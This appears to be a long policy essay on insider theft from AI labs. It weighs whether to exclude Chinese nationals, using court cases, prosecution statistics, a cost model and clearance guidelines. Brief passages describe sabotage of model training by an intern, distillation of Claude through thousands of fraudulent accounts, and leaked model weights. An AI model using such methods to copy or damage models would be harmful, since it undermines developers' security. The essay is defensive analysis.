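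A ban on Saudi citizens might have kept Alzabarah out of Twitter's systems, but it would not have applied to Abouammo, who was not a Saudi citizen. A Saudi equivalent of Article 7 also seems unlikely to have added anything, since the watch and the money were enough to recruit him.

### Thefts for a rival or a new employer

Some alleged thefts from AI companies involve no foreign country. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that Li sold about $7 million of company stock, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files about Grok, xAI's chatbot, to a personal system. According to xAI, Li tried to hide the copying but later admitted it in a meeting.

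Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order restricting Li's work for OpenAI. The order protects xAI while the case continues and is not a finding of theft. OpenAI has said it has no interest in other labs' secrets. Even if everything xAI alleged is true, the secrets would have gone from one Californian lab to another.

In two other cases, engineers took chip or defence technology. Peter Kisang Kim took trade secrets from the chipmaker Broadcom before he resigned, then consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up. A judge sentenced him to eight months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

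Chenguang Gong copied more than 3,600 files from an employer in Los Angeles, including some on technology for detecting missile launches. Prosecutors said he had applied to Chinese talent programmes for years. He pleaded guilty to one count of theft and received 46 months in prison, nearly four times Ding's sentence.

The Justice Department calls Gong a dual citizen of the United States and China, but China does not allow dual nationality, so he may have had no duty under Article 7 when he copied the files.

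The employee's citizenship is on record in five of these cases:

| Employee | Citizenship | Apparent motive | Foreign state direction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Chinese | A start-up and stock | Not proved | Theft convictions, a year in prison minus a day, appeal pending |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Saudi | Unproved; prosecutors point to plans for a job in Riyadh | Not proved; Saudi contacts alleged | Charged, free on bond |
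| Abouammo, Twitter | American | Money and a watch | Proved to a jury | Convicted in 2022, three and a half years |
| Alzabarah, Twitter | Saudi | Untested in court | Alleged | Charged after leaving the country |
| Gong, defence technology | American and, officially, Chinese | Not established | Not part of the conviction | Pleaded guilty to theft, 46 months |

### Sabotage and close relationships

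All these cases involve information, whereas the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was about sabotage. The best-known case of an insider damaging AI training happened in China, where ByteDance, TikTok's owner, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for maliciously interfering with the training of one of its models. It later sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Chinese media reported that the intern had a grievance over computing resources. If those reports are right, the case shows that one junior person can disrupt training without help from a foreign state.

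A foreign service might also reach a company through someone close to its leaders. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a person suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. NPR reported that month that the board reinstated him less than two weeks later and, citing input from the US government, said his return posed no national security risk.

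Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Newsweek reported in December that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, though lawmakers plan to continue investigating. The affair is therefore evidence of officials' worries, not of any known theft. Those worries have little to do with foreign staff, because Huang is an American citizen and, as chief executive, can see almost anything in the company.

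### Whether anyone invoked the law

Ding's indictment mentions neither the National Intelligence Law nor any intelligence officer, although his is the China-linked case where one would most expect the law to come up. He was a Chinese citizen who spent about five months in China while the uploads were going on. Prosecutors wanted to tie him to the Chinese state, and they quoted government documents to do so, including a 2017 plan for AI development and rules on generative AI.

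Prosecutors may have had legal reasons not to mention the National Intelligence Law. They didn't need to prove coercion, and suggesting that Chinese law had forced Ding to steal might have helped the defence. The absence of an intelligence officer from the case matters more. Someone acting on a request from the Ministry of State Security would have had little need to join a start-up accelerator, pitch to investors or apply to a talent programme, all of which made Ding easier to catch.

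Ambition explains nearly everything Ding did. He collected material useful for building a business, took a senior title at one company and then started his own. His references to national policy look like ordinary salesmanship, since a founder seeking customers in China has good reason to say his product fits the government's plans. The Chinese state may still have shaped his choices by making it attractive to start AI companies and join talent programmes, but those incentives work on people whether or not they have a duty under Article 7.

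Kim's conduct also has a simple commercial explanation, because he used Broadcom's secrets in his new job. Gong's motive is less clear. His applications to talent programmes suggest an interest in Chinese money or recognition, but they don't show that an official demanded the files.

A case outside AI offers better evidence of how Chinese intelligence officers approach engineers. In 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet engine technology. Xu arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to speak at a university in Nanjing in 2017, paid the engineer $3,500 plus travel costs, and later asked for more sensitive material. The FBI learned of the contact and used it to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him.

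Xu used a false name and claimed to work for a provincial science association. An officer with a cover story can't tell an engineer that Article 7 requires citizens to assist the intelligence agencies without undermining that story, which is a reason to expect few appeals to the law, at least early on. The officer could still cite it later, once the engineer knew whom they were dealing with.

### Whether coercion would stay hidden

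Someone worried about Chinese employees could answer that known cases may not include those involving coercion. If an officer threatened an engineer's parents and the engineer copied the files, nobody outside might ever know. An engineer who refused might also stay silent, because reporting the approach could put the parents in more danger and break Article 7's secrecy rule. When the FBI learns of such an approach, it may prefer to keep the case classified or turn the engineer into a double agent.

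All of that is plausible, and the small number of cases makes it harder to dismiss. If coercion lay behind a third of the China-linked thefts that reach court, the chance that three cases picked at random would include no coercion is two-thirds cubed, or about 30 per cent. The cases of Ding, Kim and Gong aren't a random sample, but even if they were, they couldn't rule out a good deal of coercion.

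Still, some coercion should come to light if it is common. A defendant whose family had been threatened would have a strong reason to tell the judge, since it could mean a shorter sentence. Some would keep quiet to protect their relatives, but probably not all. Failed attempts should surface too, because engineers who are threatened can go to their company's security team or the FBI, and some would later speak publicly.

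Threats of this kind have become public in other settings. Students have told Amnesty International about officials pressuring their families, and prosecutors proved in court that a team working for Beijing had used Xu Jin's father to pressure him. But these targets had already fallen out with the Chinese government, so they had less to lose by talking than an engineer who wants to keep visiting home.

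The absence of a public case is therefore modest evidence that officials rarely coerce engineers at American AI companies. It doesn't support the claim that coercion is widespread but hidden. Intelligence agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but they could show it to a judge in private. The court records and reporting on Anthropic's designation show no sign that the Pentagon relied on such evidence about the company's staff.

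### Ways to copy AI without an insider

A rival can obtain much of value from an American lab without recruiting anyone there. Distillation, which copies a model through its answers, requires little more than customer accounts. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

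The White House has accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In September 2026 the US government also issued an advisory about copying models through their outputs. Vetting employees does nothing to stop this kind of copying. A lab has to detect suspicious accounts, limit what they can collect, and share what it learns with other labs.

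Outsiders can also steal information from AI companies. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum the year before and taken details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and executives believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. But the break-in exposed some of the same kind of information that prosecutors say a recorder in a conference room could have captured.

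Sometimes outsiders leak material that a company has given them. Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. General expertise also spreads lawfully through the industry when companies hire from one another. In 2025, for example, the Chinese company Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist.

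Chips, the scarcest item on Mahmood's list of what China lacks, mostly get there by other routes. The Next Web mentions two recent smuggling investigations. In one, Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee, and in the other, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Employees and executives can matter in smuggling too, but through their control of shipments rather than access to an AI lab's research secrets.

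These methods can substitute for insider theft only in some cases. Distillation can teach a rival's model to imitate Claude's answers, but it doesn't reveal the weights, the failed experiments or the design of a data centre. Ding's files would have been very hard to reconstruct by asking a chatbot questions. A successful hack could yield almost anything an insider could take, but the hacker first has to get in and find it, while an employee may already have access and some idea of what is worth copying.

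Insiders are most useful to a rival for getting secrets that outsiders can't easily reach, and they will probably become more useful as labs get better at blocking fake accounts and hackers. Past cases may therefore understate how hard foreign services will try to recruit employees, whatever country they come from.

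## How well nationality predicts theft, and what exclusion costs

Before treating nationality as a warning sign, a company would need to know how often Chinese employees steal compared with everyone else. Known cases show how insiders steal, but not how often, and nobody has measured that rate at AI companies. Researchers have counted prosecutions instead, and people born in China appear in them far more often than their share of the population would suggest. But these counts miss thefts that went undetected, and none of them compares Chinese employees with other people in the same jobs.

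### Who gets prosecuted

Most of the research uses cases under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law under which Linwei Ding was charged with both theft and espionage. The lawyer Andrew Kim examined 190 cases from 1996 to 2020 in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), a study for the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans. Court records rarely give a defendant's race, so Kim inferred race from names. Of the 276 defendants, 104 (38 per cent) had Chinese names.

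The government identified only 44 per cent of the defendants with Chinese names as Chinese nationals. That is about 46 people, or one in six of all defendants. Kim assumed that defendants were American unless an indictment or press release gave another nationality, so the true number of Chinese nationals is probably higher.

In *Red Scare?*, the economists Fang and Li (2021) checked nationality more thoroughly by reading complaints and sentencing papers. Their sample runs to June 2021 and has 253 cases with 419 defendants, 35 of them companies. Again, 38 per cent of the defendants (159) had Chinese names, and 57 of those were American citizens. Even if the other 102 were all Chinese nationals, they would make up 24 per cent of the defendants. A rule against employing Chinese citizens would therefore not have covered at least three-quarters of the defendants.

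Ancestry seems to predict where stolen secrets go better than it predicts who steals. Among Fang and Li's defendants, 75 per cent had Chinese names in cases where the alleged beneficiary was in China, compared with 10 per cent where it was in the United States. That difference matters to a government worried about China in particular, but less to a lab that would be badly hurt by losing its training methods to anyone, and about half of the cases in this sample involved a domestic beneficiary.

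### Comparing rates

Comparing how often two groups steal also requires knowing how many people are in each group. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) is the best-known attempt at this comparison. Nowrasteh, of the libertarian Cato Institute think tank, found 1,485 people whom the government had identified as spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019. The definition of a spy is very broad. More than half of these people had broken arms export laws, and many of those were probably supplying Mexican drug cartels.

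Without the arms cases, 670 people remain. Of these, 296 were born in the United States and 121 in China. Nowrasteh estimated that someone born in China had a 1 in 614,000 chance each year of becoming an identified spy, compared with 1 in 25.8 million for someone born in the United States. The estimated rate for people born in China is about 42 times as high.

This is the strongest statistical evidence for the Pentagon's argument, but it is a poor guide for an AI lab. The American rate includes children, retired people and millions of workers who never see a valuable secret. People who move from China to the United States are much more likely to work in technology, so some of the difference comes from their jobs. Nowrasteh's figures also include short-term visitors from China, who rarely have access to a company's secrets, which lowers the Chinese rate. Nobody knows what the ratio would be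 among engineers with similar access.

Nowrasteh's 121 spies also include naturalised Americans, to whom Article 7 doesn't apply. Ancestry alone doesn't seem to predict spying. Only five spies in the full database were US-born Americans of Chinese ancestry. They account for 0.9 per cent of all American-born spies, compared with the group's 1.1 per cent share of the population. Five is a small number, but it doesn't support suspicion of Chinese Americans as a group.

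The database has 276 people who spied for China. Of these, 171 were born there, 65 in the United States and 20 in Taiwan. Even this count probably exaggerates the link with birthplace, because Nowrasteh assumed that foreign-born spies were working for their home country unless evidence showed otherwise.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes more firmly that nationality, but not ethnicity, predicts espionage. It lists 224 reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Where CSIS could identify who was responsible and why, 49 per cent of incidents directly involved Chinese military or government employees, 41 per cent involved private Chinese citizens and 10 per cent involved people who weren't Chinese.

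The list contains only Chinese espionage, so it can't show that Chinese nationals spy more than others. It also doesn't count the Chinese nationals who did nothing wrong, and 46 per cent of the incidents involved hacking, which often requires no insider. CSIS supports its view with the plausible argument that people who plan to return to China or have close relatives there are easier to coerce, but the list doesn't test that argument.

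Research on government spies doesn't show whether foreigners would spy more often than citizens in the same jobs. A Defense Department study by Herbig describes 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947. It can show what kinds of citizens spy, but it includes no foreigners to compare them with.

| Count | Period | Sample | Basis for "Chinese" | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
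| Kim | 1996–2020 | 276 defendants under the Economic Espionage Act | Name | 38%; about 17% known Chinese nationals |
| Fang and Li | 1996–2021 | 419 defendants under the same act, including companies | Name, then citizenship | 38%; at most 24% Chinese nationals |
| Nowrasteh, without arms cases | 1990–2019 | 670 identified spies on American soil | Birthplace | 18% |
| CSIS | Since 2000 | 224 reported incidents of Chinese espionage | State employment or citizenship | No comparison, since every incident involves China |

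### Whether prosecutions track theft

People of Chinese descent made up 16 per cent of the defendants in Kim's data before 2009 and have been a majority since then. Chinese theft may have grown that quickly as the country's technology companies expanded. Investigators may also have looked harder for it, since both the Obama administration and the first Trump administration made Chinese espionage a priority. The totals can't show how much each factor contributed to the increase.

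Selective enforcement can also hide spying by other countries. Nowrasteh notes that American prosecutors rarely pursued Israeli espionage in the mid-1990s, although the government called it significant. If officials quietly send a friendly country's spy home, the figures omit that person and the Chinese share looks larger.

Lists that rely on press releases and news reports will also contain too many Chinese cases. Kim found that the Justice Department issued press releases about 83 per cent of defendants with Chinese names and 51 per cent of those with Western names. In the cases Fang and Li added from press releases, 60 per cent of defendants had Chinese names, compared with 32 per cent in their court database. They got similar results without the added cases.

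Fang and Li tested whether prosecutors were biased against Chinese suspects. They reasoned that if prosecutors charged these suspects too readily, more of the cases would be weak and would fail. Among defendants whose cases had finished, 30.3 per cent of those with Chinese names had their charges dismissed or were acquitted, compared with 18.1 per cent of the others.

Comparing averages this way can mislead, because prosecutors might require equally strong evidence against everyone and still lose more Chinese cases if more of those cases were borderline. Fang and Li therefore separately examined arguably borderline cases and found the same pattern.

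Fugitives are a bigger problem for this result. The sample includes 33, of whom 24 had Chinese names, and none of the 33 counts as a finished case. If every fugitive was guilty, the rates would be about 24 and 17 per cent, so the gap would shrink by roughly 40 per cent. But fleeing doesn't prove guilt. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, stayed in China for years after her indictment in 2008. She then returned to face trial, and a Texas jury acquitted her on every count.

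Kim reached a similar result with a wider measure that included people convicted only of offences such as lying to investigators. By that measure, 25 per cent of defendants with Chinese names may have been innocent when the investigation began, compared with 11 per cent of those with Western names. Some of these defendants may have been guilty, because prosecutors sometimes drop charges against guilty people, for example when a judge excludes key evidence.

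Even so, weak prosecutions explain little of the overrepresentation. Removing everyone in Kim's "possibly innocent" group would lower the Chinese share of defendants only from 38 to about 35 per cent, if pending cases end the way finished ones did. Most of the Chinese defendants had committed a serious crime, usually theft. The remaining uncertainty is how many people of other backgrounds committed the same crimes but were never investigated.

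Undetected theft is even harder to estimate. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) quotes former FBI director Christopher Wray as saying that the bureau opened a new case to counter Chinese intelligence about every 12 hours, which is about 730 a year. By Kim's count, prosecutors charged an average of 16 people a year with trade secret theft or economic espionage, for all countries combined, in the first three years of the Trump administration.

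The two figures measure different things, since the FBI's cases also include hacking and political operations. To someone who fears Chinese espionage, the gap between them could mean that hundreds of spies are never prosecuted, while someone who fears profiling could conclude that hundreds of investigations find no crime. Neither reading can be ruled out without knowing how the FBI's cases ended.

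### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage that benefited China, and ended it in 2022. In *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, Yu (2024) counts 148 individual defendants, about 130 of whom had Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law written for the crimes the programme was meant to stop.

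By the end of 2021, courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. That rate is very low for federal prosecutions, partly because some cases were unfinished and some defendants were hackers in China whom American courts could not try.

The programme's record was worst at universities. According to an MIT Technology Review investigation cited by The Wire China, prosecutors indicted some 20 US-based academics but formally accused only one of stealing secrets. The others faced charges such as grant fraud and failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. Universities were also an unlikely target for theft, because academics publish most of what they discover. Academic and government research institutions were the victims in 3 per cent of the cases Kim studied.

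Some of these prosecutions succeeded, including the one against the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, but others failed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor, in January 2022. Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars from relatives and members of his church to pay for his defence, according to Freedom House, a group that monitors political freedom.

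The initiative did catch people who had spied or tried to. By the end of 2019, it had claimed 30 defendants who had operated on American soil, and Nowrasteh looked at their cases. Twelve had committed, or were charged with, economic espionage or stealing or conspiring to steal trade secrets. Four were white Americans born in the United States, including a former CIA officer and a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer.

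None of this helps much in estimating how often Chinese employees steal. Investigators searched for people with links to China, so they were bound to find mostly Chinese defendants. Many of the charges had nothing to do with theft, so it is wrong to count the 148 defendants as 148 Chinese spies.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI lab is deciding whether to stop employing Chinese nationals in technical jobs. Every input here is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

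- The lab has 3,000 technical staff (assumed).
- 600 of them are Chinese nationals (assumed).
- Each Chinese national has a 1 in 2,000 chance of stealing something valuable while at the lab (assumed).
- Everyone else has a 1 in 10,000 chance (assumed).

The lab can expect 600 ÷ 2,000 = 0.30 thieves among its Chinese staff and 2,400 ÷ 10,000 = 0.24 among the rest. Ten such labs could expect a total of three Chinese thieves and two or three others.

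If Chinese nationals are five times as likely to steal as their colleagues, excluding all 600 of them lowers the expected number of thieves at the lab by 0.30, from 0.54 to 0.24. The lab therefore loses 2,000 people for each expected thief removed, and 44 per cent of the expected theft remains.

Now suppose that 1 in 200 Chinese employees would steal. The lab would expect three thieves among them. Excluding all Chinese employees would remove 200 people for each thief and leave only about 7 per cent of the expected theft.

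| Assumed chance for Chinese nationals | Expected Chinese thieves | Expected other thieves | People excluded per thief averted | Expected theft left | Theft left if the lab refills the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 2,000 | 44% | 56% |
| 1 in 200 | 3.00 | 0.24 | 200 | 7% | 9% |

The last column is more realistic, because a lab that dismissed a fifth of its engineers would try to replace them, and some of the replacements would steal too. In the first row, where nationality doesn't affect the risk, refilling the jobs cancels the whole benefit.

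The example also assumes that China's intelligence services wouldn't react. Nowrasteh expects that they would recruit more people born elsewhere and put more effort into hacking. They already recruit many people born elsewhere, who make up 38 per cent of the people in the database who spied for China. If exclusion made officers turn to the lab's other 2,400 employees, the rate of 1 in 10,000 would rise.

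Published figures allow a rough guess at which row is closest to reality. Nowrasteh counted seven people in 2019 who stole trade secrets or committed economic espionage as Chinese spies. More than 750,000 college-educated workers of Chinese origin live in the United States, mostly in technical jobs, according to *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026), a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less military foreign policy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rate of about 1 in 107,000 a year, or 1 in 21,000 over five years at a job.

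That counts only the people whom the government caught. The true rate would be 1 in 2,000 if about ten thieves escaped for each one identified, and 1 in 200 if more than a hundred did. Ten seems quite possible, given that Google missed Ding's uploads for a year. A hundred is harder to believe across the whole technical workforce, but the rate at a frontier lab could be many times the average, because an intelligence officer has much more reason to approach someone at Anthropic than someone who writes payroll software.

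Besides the rate of theft, the lab has to weigh the harm of a theft against the value of the people it loses through exclusion. Suppose losing each researcher costs $1 million. If 1 in 2,000 would steal, averting one theft costs $2 billion, and if 1 in 200 would, it costs $200 million. The largest American court award for trade secret theft that Nowrasteh cites was $250 million, and the average was under $5 million. Preventing a theft as costly as the largest award would justify exclusion only at the higher rate, and preventing an average theft would not justify it at either rate.

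The lab could also compare exclusion with measures that apply to everyone. At the 1 in 2,000 rate, a safeguard that halved the chance of theft by any employee would prevent 0.27 expected thefts, almost as many as excluding all 600 Chinese nationals, without losing staff. At 1 in 200, exclusion would do much better.

### Who builds American AI

The figure of a fifth of technical staff is a guess, because the labs don't publish their employees' nationalities, but figures for the wider field suggest it isn't unreasonable. Just Security cites two counts of AI researchers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70 per cent of leading researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, looked at researchers with papers at leading AI conferences.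 According to Just Security, 38 per cent of them had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

Nowrasteh cites an older figure that 27 per cent of AI researchers who ended up working in the United States were from China. Kraus wrote in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (November 2025) that about a third of elite AI researchers come from India or China, and that some 72 per cent took their first degree outside the United States. The figures vary because the sources define "elite" differently and count different things. All of them measure origins or education rather than citizenship, so they overstate how many people a rule against Chinese citizens would remove.

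The figures show roughly how much American AI depends on people who arrived as foreign students or workers. Government contractors depend on them too. For example, the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) reports that 58 per cent of computer scientists and mathematicians with doctorates were born abroad.

Most Chinese researchers who train in the United States stay. Simon cites National Science Foundation data showing that 83 per cent of Chinese science and engineering PhDs who graduated between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. Among earlier graduates, 85 to 95 per cent were still there after five years. These figures cover all of science and engineering, not just AI, but they make it hard to argue that American universities are mainly training researchers for China.

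The number of Chinese students at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, and Simon's figures imply that it had fallen to about 266,000 by 2024–25. Almost 63,000 of those remaining were studying mathematics or computer science. The pandemic, American visa rules and better Chinese universities may all have contributed to the decline, so it should not be blamed entirely on suspicion of Chinese students.

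### Whether suspicion drives scientists away

Even without a ban, some people will leave or stay away if they expect investigators to treat them as suspects. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after three years of the China Initiative. About six in ten had thought about leaving the country. Xie's team also tracked the addresses on published papers and found that more scientists were moving from American institutions to Chinese ones.

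People who think about leaving may not leave, and those who were upset may have been more likely to answer the survey. The publication data are better evidence because they record actual moves. But Chinese universities were also offering more money and better laboratories in those years, so the data don't show how many people left because of the initiative. Kraus mentions an economics paper that similarly suggests tensions during Trump's first term repelled some Chinese researchers.

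The Chinese government is eager to recruit researchers from abroad. Nowrasteh reports that China had more than 200 talent recruitment plans, and that one of them, the Thousand Talents Plan, had signed up over 7,000 people by 2017, though its original target was 2,000. The plan offered a starting bonus of about $150,000. Its successor, Qiming, also recruits leading researchers with no ties to China, according to Just Security. In 2025 China introduced a "K visa" for young foreign scientists and engineers.

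Legal recruitment can do more damage than theft. According to a report by the intelligence company Strider, which the National Academies cites, China recruited at least 162 scientists who had worked at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021 to return and work on military research. Dismissing AI researchers from American labs now would give them a strong reason to take what they already know to a Chinese competitor, even if, as some people would argue, the Los Alamos scientists should never have been let in.

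The United States has made the mistake of excluding a Chinese-born scientist before. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, worked on American missiles during the Second World War. In the 1950s officials accused him of being a communist on weak evidence, took away his security clearance and held him under house arrest for five years before letting him go to China. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who knew him, called it "the stupidest thing this country ever did." Qian then led the development of China's ballistic missiles.

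Qian was exceptional, and most researchers who leave won't transform Chinese AI. But his case shows that a country can lose far more by driving out one person than through most thefts.

### If one theft is catastrophic

Supporters of exclusion can reply that the same is true of thefts. Court awards mostly concern things like seeds, paint and software. The weights of the best AI model might help a rival state find flaws in American computer networks or design weapons, and no court has had to put a dollar value on such a loss. If one theft could do $100 billion of damage, preventing it by giving up 2,000 researchers at $1 million each would be well worth the $2 billion cost. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for the technology policy think tank ITIF, Tromblay (2025) calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage.

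This argument points to a weakness in the best-known calculation on the other side. Nowrasteh estimated that ending all immigration and travel from China would cost $48.8 billion in the first year. If each theft costs $250 million, the ban would have to stop 195 economic spies a year to break even, about 28 times the number the government identified in 2019. But if a single theft could cost $50 billion, preventing one such theft a year would be enough.

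Most of that $48.8 billion also comes from lost tourism and students' spending, which a rule limited to AI labs wouldn't affect. So Nowrasteh makes a strong case against a national ban, but the result is little help in deciding whether a lab should employ Chinese nationals.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that a few thefts matter enormously. Nowrasteh describes research by the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson on East Germany, whose spies stole industrial secrets from West Germany in the 1970s and 1980s. The economists estimated that without that spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower by the end of the Cold War. Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain.

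The same research gives a reason for doubt, because East German industry eventually fell too far behind to use the best secrets its spies sent home. China's AI companies are much better able to use what they steal, even with their shortage of chips. Kraus argues almost the opposite, that China is already so close behind in AI that it has limited gains to make from copying.

Estimates of the total cost of theft won't settle this. The best-known one puts the cost of China's trade secret theft, counterfeit goods and pirated software at $225 billion to $600 billion a year. The National Academies traced it to a 2017 commission report, which got most of the total by assuming that trade secret theft costs 1 to 3 per cent of American GDP. At the top of the range, the secrets stolen each year would be worth as much as the whole country spends on research and development. A separate CSIS estimate put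 the loss from Chinese cyber espionage at $20 billion to $30 billion. Neither estimate measures the value of a single set of model weights.

A catastrophic theft would do the same damage whatever the thief's nationality, which is a deeper problem for supporters of exclusion. In the worked example, at the 1 in 2,000 rate, excluding every Chinese national still leaves 0.24 expected thieves, 44 per cent of the original number. A lab that believes one theft could cost $100 billion can't accept that risk, so it needs strict controls on everyone who can copy the weights. With those controls in place, excluding Chinese nationals prevents fewer thefts than before, but the lab loses just as many researchers.

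Supporters of exclusion have a stronger case if they narrow the rule. Suppose that only 30 of the 3,000 employees can copy the weights, and that six of those 30 are Chinese nationals. Moving those six to other work would disrupt the lab very little, so it could be worthwhile even if it averted only a small risk. The risk of weight theft is also concentrated in those 30 jobs, so the case for considering nationality is much stronger there than for the other 594 Chinese employees. But with so few people involved, the lab could also vet each one closely, and would have less need to rely on nationality.

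## How insider-threat screening works

Vetting people individually takes more work than checking their passports, because an employer has to decide whom to check, what to ask, and what to do about a worrying answer. Governments have long experience of this. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) include minimum standards for US federal agencies' insider-threat programmes and an executive order on protecting classified networks. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021), which is for British contractors, starts with a risk assessment, then covers screening, continuing checks, monitoring and investigations.

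AI companies can copy this sequence, but they can't search intelligence files. They also have less power to make people tell the truth, because lying on a government clearance form is a federal crime, while someone who lies to a private employer usually risks only losing the job.

### From hiring to departure

The process starts with jobs rather than people. The company lists what each role can access and ranks the roles by the worst damage someone in them could do. A recruiter might leak salaries, while an engineer who maintains the storage system might be able to copy an unreleased model. Job titles are a poor guide, because a junior engineer may have permissions that a vice-president lacks. The company also needs to review the ranking regularly, since people gain permissions as they move between projects.

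Next, the company confirms that applicants are who they say they are, and checks their degrees, past jobs and criminal records. A false identity can make every later check useless, because the company investigates the wrong person. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

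For sensitive roles, the company then asks about foreign contacts and finances, including relatives abroad, second jobs and debts. Much of this screening depends on the employee answering honestly. Lyons (2026) pointed out in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage.

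The questions are still useful when people lie. A company can often prove that someone hid a second job long before it could prove spying, and the lie may be enough to justify removing their access.

Employees may also fail to recognise an approach from a foreign service. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, said that one may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). A company will learn more by asking staff to report a new acquaintance who keeps asking about work than by telling them to report spies.

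After hiring someone, the company gives them only the access their job requires. An engineer who improves a model's answers may need to query it but not to copy its weights. For the most dangerous actions, the company can require a second person's approval, so a thief would need an accomplice. The same limits have to cover AI agents, because an agent that works with an engineer's permissions can open whatever the engineer can.

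The company also records what people do with their access. In most industries, logging who opened which file is enough. Just Security recommends that AI labs also log the inputs and outputs of internal models, because a model can produce sensitive information that was never in a file. Someone also has to review the logs. Google had network records of Linwei Ding's uploads but didn't search them until he had been uploading files for 19 months.

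Ding's case also shows why companies need to repeat their checks. The Chinese start-up offered him a job three years after Google hired him, so no check at hiring could have found the offer. Debt, marriage, a parent's illness or a new business partner can also change an employee's situation after hiring.

When someone resigns, the company closes their accounts, collects their equipment and reviews their recent downloads. The last few weeks of employment deserve particular attention because Peter Kisang Kim took Broadcom's secrets before he left, and xAI alleges that Xuechen Li copied files after accepting a job at OpenAI. A lab in California can enforce confidentiality agreements against former staff, but it generally can't stop them from joining a rival, because the state voids nearly all non-compete agreements.

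### How the clearance guidelines treat foreign ties

The American government uses Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4) to decide who may see classified information. The directive took effect in June 2017, the same month as China's National Intelligence Law. Its 13 guidelines, reprinted in the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017), cover subjects such as drug use and debt.

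Officials weigh everything they know about a person, good and bad, and resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant can fail without having done anything wrong.

Normally only American citizens can hold a clearance. Among citizens, SEAD-4 forbids discrimination by national origin, and a nominee restated that policy in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025). Adjudicators apply the same guidelines to a naturalised American born in Chengdu as to someone born in Ohio, though the person born in Chengdu will usually have more to explain.

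Under the guideline on **foreign influence**, relatives, friends, property or business interests abroad count against applicants if they create a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation, or a conflict of interest. Officials also consider which country is involved, including whether it is known to target Americans for sensitive information, so parents in China count against an applicant more than parents in Canada.

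The foreign preference guideline covers conduct such as working for a foreign government or failing to report a foreign passport. A second citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone.

| Guideline | What can raise a concern | What can ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Close relatives in a risky country; substantial property or business there; undisclosed contacts | Casual, infrequent contact; deep ties to the United States; prompt reports of requests or threats |
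| Foreign preference | Work for a foreign government; an unreported passport | Citizenship that came only from birth or parents; willingness to renounce it |
| Finances | Unpaid debts; wealth with no known source | A cause such as divorce or illness, handled responsibly; steady repayment; proof that the money is legal |

Suppose a naturalised engineer in Seattle phones their parents in Chengdu every Sunday. The engineer can't claim that the contact is casual, but they can point to 15 years in the United States, an American spouse and children, no property in China, and a record of reporting odd approaches. That may not be enough to get a clearance, because clearance judges hold applicants with close relatives in hostile countries to a very high standard.

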